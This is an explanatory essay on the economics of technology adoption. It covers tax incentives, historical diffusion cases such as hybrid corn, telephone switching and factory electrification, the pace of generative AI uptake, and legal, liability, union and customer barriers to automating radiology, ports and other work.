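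In a 2020 paper, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo calculated effective tax rates, which combine taxes on pay and profits with the deductions firms can claim. They put the US rate on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent for much of the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. They estimated that an ideal balance between the two rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

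The difference in tax rates is well supported, but the employment figure depends on a model's assumptions about how strongly people respond to higher take-home pay and how much less firms and savers would invest if capital were taxed more. Someone who thinks investment is very sensitive to taxes could accept the estimated tax rates and still oppose raising the tax on machines.

Part of the low tax rate on machines comes from rules about when firms can deduct their cost from taxable profit. Firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, but traditionally had to spread the cost of a machine over several years. A US law of July 2025 lets firms deduct the full cost of most new equipment and purchased software in the first year. The rule covers property acquired after 19 January 2025 and has no end date. Under the previous law, the share that firms could deduct immediately had dropped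 to 40 per cent and was due to reach zero in 2027. The new law also lets firms immediately deduct the cost of research and software development done in the United States. For the previous three years, they had to spread that cost over five years.

The 5 per cent estimate is probably still a reasonable guide, since it also covered a period when firms could deduct the full cost immediately. Immediate deduction gives firms only a modest gain because it brings forward tax savings they would receive anyway. For a $100,000 machine and a corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, it saves $21,000 in tax. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves the same total, but at 5 per cent interest those savings are worth about $18,200 today. Immediate deduction therefore gives the firm a one-off gain of about $2,800. By comparison, the employer's share of payroll tax on a $45,000 salary is about $3,400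 every year, although economists think workers end up bearing much of it through lower pay.

The new rules make little direct difference to firms that rent AI, because they could already deduct subscriptions as ordinary expenses. Companies that buy the chips and servers benefit, and may pass on some of the saving through lower prices.

A tax break for machines doesn't always reduce employment in the firms that use it. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Mark Curtis and colleagues studied US factories that benefited to different degrees from earlier rules for faster deductions. The factories that gained more invested more and also hired more workers. Cheaper equipment lowered their costs and allowed them to expand, and many of the new machines needed people to operate them. The deductions applied to almost all equipment, from forklifts to robots, so the result doesn't contradict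 the claim that low taxes encourage firms to automate particular tasks.

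## Why adoption takes years or decades

A machine can do a task well and cost less than the people who do it now, yet still take decades to reach most of the firms that could use it. Some of this delay is sensible, because a buyer may gain by waiting for a better model, or local labour may still be cheap. Much of the rest occurs because firms need time to change everything connected with the task.

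### The S-shaped curve

Most new technologies spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last users come in. On a graph, the share of users over time looks like a stretched S. Economists often describe it with the logistic formula:

P = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of users at time t, K is the ceiling at which growth stops, b sets the speed, a sets the date, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Growth is slow at the start because few people use the technology yet, fastest halfway to the ceiling, and slow again near the end because few potential users remain.

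The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn*, his 1957 thesis, fitted this formula to the spread of a new kind of maize seed in 31 American states. For Iowa, counting years from 1940, he found a ceiling of 100 per cent and a speed of 1.02, which make a about 2.23. The formula then gives:

| Year | Share of Iowa's maize land with hybrid seed |
|---|---|
| 1935 | 5% |
| 1936 | 14% |
| 1937 | 30% |
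| 1938 | 55% |
| 1939 | 77% |
| 1940 | 90% |

Hybrid seed's share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Adoption in Alabama started about twelve years later and levelled off at 80 per cent. Iowa took 4.3 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its final share, and Alabama took 8.6.

Alabama's farmers started late mainly because they lacked suitable seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and they had few good ones for the South until the mid-1940s, as Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most. Once farmers could buy suitable seed, how fast they adopted it depended largely on profit. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere, but 15 per cent is 7.5 extra bushels on an acre that yields 50, and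 only 3 on an acre that yields 20. Nearly all farmers first tried hybrids on only part of their land, and a big gain was also easier to notice in such a trial.

The S-curve summarises past adoption much better than it forecasts future adoption. Griliches could estimate the ceilings because most of the change had already happened, whereas early data fit many different ceilings. The formula describes the share of people who use a technology at all. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the formula no longer fits once researchers count how intensively people use the technology.

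### How long technologies take to reach a country

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. They inferred each lag from the shape of the curve showing how a technology's use grew, because most countries have no record of when use began.

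Adoption lags vary widely around the average. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported a standard deviation of 39 years, and differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Newer technologies had shorter lags, by 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented, according to a passage from their work quoted by the Foresight Institute. This acceleration began long before digital technology.

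Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their averages are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
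| Tractor | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The fall in adoption lags is probably real but smaller than it looks. The data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, and countries where 4G arrived late may not yet have enough data to appear. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Solar power shows that a recent technology can still spread slowly, although its lag depends on counting from a 1954 laboratory cell that cost far too much for general use.

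These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that, after adoption, developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. Even within one rich country, a technology usually takes 15 to 30 years to spread from a tenth of users to nine-tenths, according to a study of 265 innovations that Manuelli and Seshadri cite in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*.

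### Tractors and the value of waiting

American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and many economists have thought that farmers were too slow to replace them with tractors. The historian Sally Clarke estimated in 1991 that only half of the Corn Belt farmers who would have profited from a tractor in 1929 owned one. Tractor prices seem to support this view, because the average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, adjusted for inflation, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s.

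Manuelli and Seshadri think this comparison ignores two changes. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages, after inflation, hardly changed from 1910 to about 1930, then halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Wages mattered because working with horses took more labour, so tractors made more sense when wages were high.

Manuelli and Seshadri tested the explanation with a model in which farmers can rent any machine, animal or field by the year, know how everything works, and choose the cheapest combination. They fed in the actual prices, wages, interest rates and tractor quality for 1910 to 1960, and the model produced an S-shaped adoption curve close to the real one. It predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s when only wages were fixed at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade when only tractor quality was.

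A farmer can gain by waiting for a better machine even when today's is already profitable. Suppose a tractor costs $10,000, lasts ten years and saves $2,000 a year, and next year's model will cost the same but save $3,000. Ignoring interest and resale, a farmer who waits gives up $2,000 in the first year and then gains an extra $1,000 in each of the next nine. Renting doesn't remove the problem, because an owner whose tractor will soon be out of date has to charge a higher rent to cover its loss of value.

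Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test how well it fits. The result also doesn't prove that every farmer who wanted a tractor could get a loan. But it shows that a slow, S-shaped spread is weak evidence of ignorance or resistance. The result is also consistent with what happened after the Mississippi flood of 1927, when planters turned to tractors only after losing their cheap labour.

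### Ninety years to automate the telephone

Cheap labour and poor machines explain much less of the delay in automating telephone switching. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines this delay at AT&T, which dominated US telephone service for most of the twentieth century. At first, every call went through an operator, who asked the caller for a number and plugged a wire into a switchboard. In a large city, a second operator at another exchange often had to complete the connection.

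In 1889 Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch, which connected calls without an operator. A few small telephone companies bought his system, but AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found no worthwhile savings and no better service. Automatic equipment did not match operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T advised its regional companies to install it in large cities, and its engineers expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

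The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. Machines replaced the last local operators on the network in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, California.

Lack of money or information can't easily explain why AT&T was slow to adopt automatic switches. It was the largest company in the country, made its own equipment and had tested the switches for years. It also had a strong motive to automate, since operators made up more than half of its workforce by the 1920s.

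#### The operator's links to everything else

Connecting calls is a narrow task, but AT&T had built its business around the people who did it. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers, dealt with emergencies and helped callers who had trouble. The telephones had no dials, because callers only had to speak to an operator.

Even telephone numbers were a problem. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits on the dial, so callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this small invention.

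Converting each exchange to dial service involved many tasks. The local telephone company rewired the exchange and sometimes put up a new building. It gave customers new telephones, numbers and directories, and taught them to dial through newspapers, radio, short films and demonstrations. It hired mechanics, and found temporary operators for posts that would disappear on the day of the switch. Some customers resented having to do the operator's work. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, and newspapers reported the job losses.

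Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm in this position may change nothing for years. Suppose ten activities all depend on one shared task. Automating the shared task saves 10 cents in each activity, but a mismatch between the machine and the old manual methods costs 15 cents, so the firm loses 5 cents per activity. If the firm also automates the activities, the mismatch disappears and the firm saves 20 cents in each, but it has to pay for eleven investments instead of one. The firm may do best to keep the old system until the machines improve or it sells enough to justify changing everything together.

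This also explains why hybrid seed spread so much faster. A farmer could plant it with the same equipment, in the same field and at the same time of year.

#### Why small towns waited

The links between tasks help explain the first thirty years of delay in automating telephone exchanges. But by the 1920s AT&T had a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and the size of local markets better explains the next sixty years.

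If a network has Q subscribers, the number of possible connections between them is Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2. That is about 500,000 connections for 1,000 subscribers, and about 50 million for 10,000. A network of 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators in a big city therefore had far more exchanges and routes to deal with, and the cost of serving each extra subscriber rose as the network grew. An automatic switch saved a lot of money there and very little in a small town. By 1940 the difference was striking:

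| Size rank of city in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Smaller | 7% |

Automatic telephone switching was profitable mainly in cities, and in 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas, where companies had less reason to adopt it. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to the automatic system. Some of the earliest buyers of Strowger's system, however, were small rural companies that found it hard to staff a switchboard all night.

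AT&T's managers complained of rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators, which is consistent with the evidence that scarce labour encourages automation. But the shortage seems to have come from AT&T's own growth rather than from general competition for workers, since Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert earlier.

Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have made AT&T, a regulated monopoly, replace its manual exchanges faster, partly because regulation let the company raise its prices to pay for new equipment and competitors would have divided the market into smaller pieces. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. These comparisons are good evidence that AT&T was not unusually slow, but they provide little evidence about the effect of competition,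 because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

### Factories designed around a steam engine

Electric power was similarly tied to the rest of the factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. According to an article on the History News Network, owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. This layout suited the engine better than the work, and the shafts had to turn even when most of the machines were idle.

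New York and London had power stations by the early 1880s. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David asked why factories took another forty years to become much more productive. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to pass half.

Many owners first used electric motors to turn the old shafts, often one motor for each group of machines. This saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter and cheaper building. Removing the overhead belts made room for cranes and better lighting, and workers could stop one machine for repair while the others kept running. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to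 Wires*, concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and equipment.

Factory owners had good reasons not to rebuild at once. They had already paid for working steam plants in sound buildings, and electricity was expensive until large power stations lowered its price. So motors on individual machines spread first in growing industries, which were building new factories anyway.

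Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s. David linked about half of the acceleration to the growing use of electric motors. His estimate is a correlation across industries, and assembly lines and tighter limits on immigration arrived in the same decade, so the exact share is uncertain. The change in factory layout is much better documented.

### The productivity J-curve

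Unlike a new factory building, much of the work of reorganising a firm is not recorded in the accounts as an investment. Staff spend months designing procedures, training one another and correcting records, and statisticians generally count their hours as an input without counting the result as output.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows how adopting a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose an office handles 1,000 invoices in 100 hours of work a week. It buys a new system, and for a year its staff spend 10 of those hours reorganising around it. They handle only 900 invoices a week, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the reorganisation is also valuable work. When it is complete, all 100 hours go on invoices again and the office handles 1,300. On a graph, measured productivity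 dips and then rises well above its starting point, like the letter J.

| | Hours on invoices | Hours on reorganising | Invoices | Invoices per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the change | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 1,300 | 13 |

Official productivity figures understate progress while a technology is being adopted. Later they can overstate it, because they attribute the whole gain to that year's work and none of it to the earlier investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that correcting for investments of this kind in computer hardware and software would raise the official level of US productivity in 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

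That number depends heavily on the estimated value of hidden investment, which nobody records. The estimate relies partly on share prices, which also reflect monopoly profits and changes in investors' mood. The J-curve also doesn't justify treating weak productivity as evidence that a boom is coming, because a technology that will never pay off can produce disappointing figures too.

### When workers lose by using a better tool

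A firm may fail to adopt a tool that needs almost no reorganisation if its workers would lose money by using it. David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry, Shamyla Chaudry, Amit Khandelwal and Eric Verhoogen tested this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, in a study published in 2017. Workers there cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. The researchers designed a die that fitted the pentagons closer together and wasted less material, and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms.

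Nearly all of the firms stood to gain from the die, yet after 15 months only a handful were using it. The researchers suspected that this was because of how firms paid their cutters. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and the unfamiliar die slowed them down at first. Some cutters told their firm's owner that the die did not work well.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in some of these firms about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the new die. Significantly more of these firms then adopted it. Owners could have paid such a bonus themselves, since it was tiny compared with what a firm could save. But they depended on their cutters for information about the die, and many seem not to have realised that a bonus was worth paying.

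The second experiment involved only about thirty firms, and the die was not a case of automation because it saved material rather than labour. Still, the same problem could easily arise with automation. An accounts clerk who finds a way to automate half of her job may be given more work or lose the job, and her manager may have no way of learning that it is possible except from her.

### Is AI spreading faster?

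AI avoids several causes of delay. A worker can open a chatbot on a computer the firm already owns, without waiting for a new building or a technician. A subscription costs little, and users have less reason to wait because they get better models without replacing anything. People can also give instructions in ordinary language, whereas telephone customers had to learn to dial.

Early figures show fast adoption of generative AI. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39.5 per cent of working-age Americans used it less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to general commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached about the same level three years after IBM launched its first model.

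AI's lead over computers was smaller at work, where 28 per cent of employees used AI in 2024 and 25 per cent used a computer in 1984. The lead has since grown. Workplace use of AI had reached 45 per cent by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Computers did not reach a similar share until about 1993.

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate how fast AI has spread relative to computers. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, so a worker with one on the desk in 1984 probably used it for much of the day, whereas many AI users open a chatbot only occasionally. The starting dates are also debatable, because hobbyists were buying small computers years before IBM sold any, and programmers had used language models before ChatGPT. AI has clearly reached individual workers faster than computers did, but this does not show that firms are reorganising faster.

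Most companies have bought AI tools for their staff but have not worked out what to do next, according to *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), which draws on interviews and a private dinner of personnel executives. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, said individuals report gains that don't show up in their company's results. For instance, AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up decisions about what to do with the code.

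Peck also reports that revenue per worker has been flat at large US companies outside the biggest technology firms. This roughly fits the early years of the J-curve, but it would also happen if AI were of little use to these companies. Some of the people she quotes earn money by advising companies on reorganisation, so they have an interest in saying it is necessary. But in its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic also lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle, even though it would gain from giving the opposite impression.

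Software development is the main exception. Programmers could adopt AI with few other changes, because their work was already in digital files, they had automatic tests to catch many errors, and they could build their own tools to connect AI to their work. Most office work has fewer of these advantages.

### The case for slow diffusion, and a reply

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, individuals choosing to use those products, and organisations changing to accommodate them. A new model may greatly speed up the first stage. But firms still have to learn where a product fails, rewrite procedures and retrain people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace at which people and institutions change limits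 how quickly firms can do this.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, because developers learn about rare failures only by using a system in real conditions, and must expand that use gradually. They were unimpressed by the rapid adoption that Bick, Blandin and Deming reported in 2024, because AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours in the same survey.

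In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that firms are slow to adopt AI because current models lack important abilities, especially the ability to learn on the job. He noted that firms routinely hire people, even though applicants are hard to judge and new employees take months to become useful. An AI worker with human abilities would be much easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's documents and messages within minutes, and any copy could have the skills that another had learned. If he is right, slow adoption would end when models acquire the missing abilities.

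The telephone case partly supports Patel. AT&T had to change its numbers, telephones and billing because the automatic switch could do only one part of an operator's work. A machine that could listen to a caller, find the number, connect the call and write the ticket would have required far fewer changes. The closer AI comes to doing everything a worker does, the less a firm has to reorganise around it. In Epoch AI's tests, no model met the group's standard for employees on any task, which suggests that AI's missing abilities are still a large part of why adoption is slow.

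But the models' limitations can't fully explain slow adoption. Bick and colleagues' 2026 survey found that people who do the same task with access to much the same software differ widely in whether they use AI for it. Better models alone would not remove reasons such as an employer's ban or a worker's fear of losing pay. Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out that a new employee joins a firm whose procedures and security rules were designed for people and whose managers are used to supervising them. Firms have much less experience of supervising a thousand copies of one program, which might all make the same mistake on the same day.

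Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about large organisations over the next few years, but "decades" is harder to defend. Their historical cases involve buildings, wires and machines that took years to wear out, while firms can replace software quickly. AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as converting old records or writing the code that connects two systems. New firms may not need to reorganise at all. A new accounting firm can design its work around AI from the start, just as growing industries put motors on every machine while older factories kept their shafts. Established firms may then have to change faster or lose customers.

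## Law, liability, bargaining and customers who want a person

A firm may not be free to use a machine even if the machine does the task well, costs less than the worker and fits the firm's procedures. The law may require a licensed person, insurers may refuse to cover the machine's mistakes, or a union contract may forbid its use. Customers who prefer a person may also go to another firm.

### Who answers for a misread scan

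In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that software would soon outperform radiologists. He thought it might take as long as ten years, according to Inside Story, and those ten years have now passed.

By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 76 per cent of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Some of the radiology programs beat radiologists in tests. But most detect only one finding in one type of image, as Deena Mousa explains in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, so a program that finds nodules in a chest scan will not report a broken rib. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals whose scans were not used to train the program.

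Newer programs draft entire radiology reports. The FDA gave one for chest X-rays its "breakthrough" designation in June 2026 (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026), and a second company announced that November that it had received the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval.

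Medical imaging software can reach the US market by two routes. If a doctor will still read the scan and sign the report, the maker only has to show that the program performs as well as one already on sale. If no doctor will read the scan, the maker must also show that the program rejects scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. IDx-DR, one of the few programs to meet this requirement, checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is approved only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor.

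Approval does not settle who pays for mistakes. When a doctor signs the report, an injured patient can sue the doctor, and the doctor's insurer pays. Insurers are much warier of software working alone, because a fault in a program can harm patients at every hospital that uses it, and the claims would arrive together. A radiologist's bad habit harms only that radiologist's patients. Mousa reports that standard policies now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR's maker avoided this problem by insuring the product itself and promising to compensate clinics for its errors, provided they follow the label's instructions.

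In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for a program that reports some mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) as normal without any radiologist seeing them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). The program may do this only when the image is clearly normal, and it passes the rest to radiologists. A monitoring system can switch the program off at a clinic if measures such as the clinic's cancer detection rate move outside set limits.

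Vara's main evidence is a German study of 461,818 women. With the program's help, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when two radiologists read each image without it, and they called slightly fewer women back for further tests. But radiologists were still responsible for every image and chose when to use the program, so the study is weaker evidence about what happens when no radiologist checks the images.

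Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the law is now the main obstacle to automating radiology. In March 2026 he said that he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI at once if the rules allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Programs would read the images first, and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who runs another hospital group, said on the same panel that for women not at high risk, his group's AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 when it classifies a mammogram as normal.

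That error rate sounds tiny partly because few women have cancer. At the rates in the German study, about 60 women in 10,000 do, so missing 3 would mean missing about one cancer in twenty. Radiologists in ordinary US screening miss roughly one in eight. Lubarsky's figure would therefore support Katz, but it comes from a panel discussion rather than a published trial. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. Neither man is neutral, because if Katz were right, he would save money and Suhail would lose work.

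### Why radiologists are still in demand

The number of practising radiologists in the United States grew from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, and hospitals increased training positions from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number of radiologists per capita hardly changed.

Mousa's article puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) puts it at $571,000, and AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* puts it at $609,684. The lowest figure is 48 per cent above average pay in 2015. US consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over the same decade, so by that estimate the real increase was about 9 per cent.

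Doctors are ordering more scans, partly because the population is ageing, and this, rather than the law, has raised demand for radiologists. Elizabeth Rula of the Neiman Institute, which studies health policy for the profession, calls rising scan volumes the main driver of the radiologist shortage (Radiology Business, *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*). On the institute's projections, the shortage would continue, because the supply of radiologists would grow by nearly 26 per cent over 30 years while the use of imaging would grow by 17 to 27 per cent, depending on the type of scan (Radiology Business, *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*).

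The law does not fully explain the slow adoption either. Radiologists are free to use AI as an assistant, yet Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 per cent used it. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun to test or use AI in radiology, only 19 per cent reported high success. The programs' narrow range is a more likely reason than the rules. Legal barriers probably matter most in breast screening, where radiologists look at large numbers of similar images, nearly all of them normal.

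Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36 per cent of their time reading them, and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the total included meals and the time of specialists who mostly perform procedures, so the radiologists people imagine replacing probably read scans for much more of the day.

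The share of the working day that radiologists spend reading scans affects what would happen if the law changed. Suppose AI took over half of all reading and everything else stayed the same. If reading fills 36 per cent of the day, each scan would need 18 per cent less of radiologists' time, and the number of scans would have to grow by 22 per cent to restore total hours. If reading fills 60 per cent, each scan would need 30 per cent less time, and the number of scans would have to grow by 43 per cent. In either case hospitals would fill their vacancies before they dismissed anyone, but in the second case 30 years of projected growth would not be enough to keep every radiologist busy.

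### What the dockworkers' contract forbids

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have won limits on automation by bargaining. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike for three days in October 2024. The following February, its members approved a contract that covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and raises pay by 62 per cent over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

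The text that the union agreed with the employers' alliance, USMX, sets these rules until the end of September 2030:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals or container-handling machines that work without people | Forbidden |
| Remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships | Forbidden |
| Automation or AI for clerical work | Forbidden |
| Remotely operated cranes for stacking containers in the yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time |
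| Other new technology | Allowed once both sides agree on staffing, or an arbitrator decides |

The last rule lets the union delay a plan but not veto it. An employer must announce its plan before buying anything, and then has 120 days to reach a deal with the local union. If they fail, a joint committee gets 30 days to settle the dispute and another 30 to send it to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and the union may stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

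The operator rule for yard cranes removes much of the saving from partial automation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes cranes at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, that travel part of the way by themselves. A worker watching a video feed lifts and places the containers, so one person can look after several cranes. The rule leaves staffing unchanged for cranes already in use, but an employer that buys new ones has to pay for an operator for each during the busiest periods.

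The union has also accepted machines in exchange for payment. Containers eliminated much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo at the docks, and since 1960 employers have paid a royalty on each ton that arrives in a container packed by someone else. The royalties pay for bonuses and health care.

Fortune (2025) reports that employers argue US ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. *Robots On the Loading Dock* reports that Rotterdam's automated cranes are 40 per cent more productive than conventional terminals. But it also reports that remote-controlled ship cranes there move up to 30 containers an hour, compared with 25 to 28 for manual cranes, an advantage of at most 7 to 20 per cent.

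Comparisons across many ports favour the union's side. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 per cent. The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than others. A terminal owner can still profit from slower automated cranes if the savings on wages are large enough, but ships and their customers then wait longer.

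The evidence on jobs is just as divided. In 2023 the ILA's president showed members a video blaming automation for the loss of some 600 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach (S&P Global, 2023). A study that West Coast employers commissioned found that paid hours there had grown faster at the two automated terminals than at the others, because the automated terminals handled more cargo.

The ILA's leadership told members during the talks that the union accepts new technology "only when a human being remains at the helm". The 62 per cent pay rise makes each worker more expensive to employ. Employers will therefore have a stronger reason to automate in 2030 than they had in 2024, and the union will have to win the same limits again.

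### Petrol pumps, train crews and therapists

Some laws require a person to be present, whatever the employer and the union prefer. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, on the grounds that amateurs might start fires. A self-service pump automates only the measuring and charging and leaves the rest to the customer, but it removes the need for an attendant. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans in New Jersey and Oregon raised the price of petrol by a few cents a gallon.

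Oregon ended its 72-year ban on self-service gas in August 2023, though stations in the more populous counties must still staff as many pumps as they leave for self-service. Drivers can now fill their own tanks in every state except New Jersey, so the risk of fire is a weak argument for New Jersey's ban.

The case for requiring train crews is harder to judge. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most US trains, with exceptions. It argued that the second person helps prevent accidents and deal with emergencies. In 2019 it had dropped an earlier proposal because it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. The mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains in Western Australia with nobody on board since 2018, but on its own tracks, through country where very few people live.

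Union agreements and some state laws delayed the loss of firemen's jobs on American railways but did not prevent it. Firemen kept a steam engine's fire burning. Diesel locomotives have no such fire, yet many carried firemen for decades because the agreements and laws required it. In 1963 arbitrators let the railways eliminate most of the posts in freight trains and yards.

Legislators have begun to write similar rules for AI. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling and notes. In California, a qualified person must teach each community college course, and only a doctor or other licensed professional may refuse insurance coverage for a treatment because it is medically unnecessary.

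Such laws work best where someone has to pay a provider or get a signature. The Illinois law can stop companies from selling AI therapy, but people can still describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot. If enough of them find that helpful, therapists will lose clients without anyone breaking the law.

### Paying for a person

Customers can keep a job from being automated even when no rule protects it. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a total of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent if AI were better than people and cheaper. But they rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists however good and cheap the AI was.

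Some opposition to AI seems to be a matter of principle. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes research finding that most American opponents of AI would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. However, surveys like this record what people think others should be allowed to do, or how they expect to feel, and respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion.

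Experiments with real choices also show a preference for people. In a study published in 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered business students a free stress assessment. Forty per cent signed up when a doctor would do it, and 26 per cent when a computer would.

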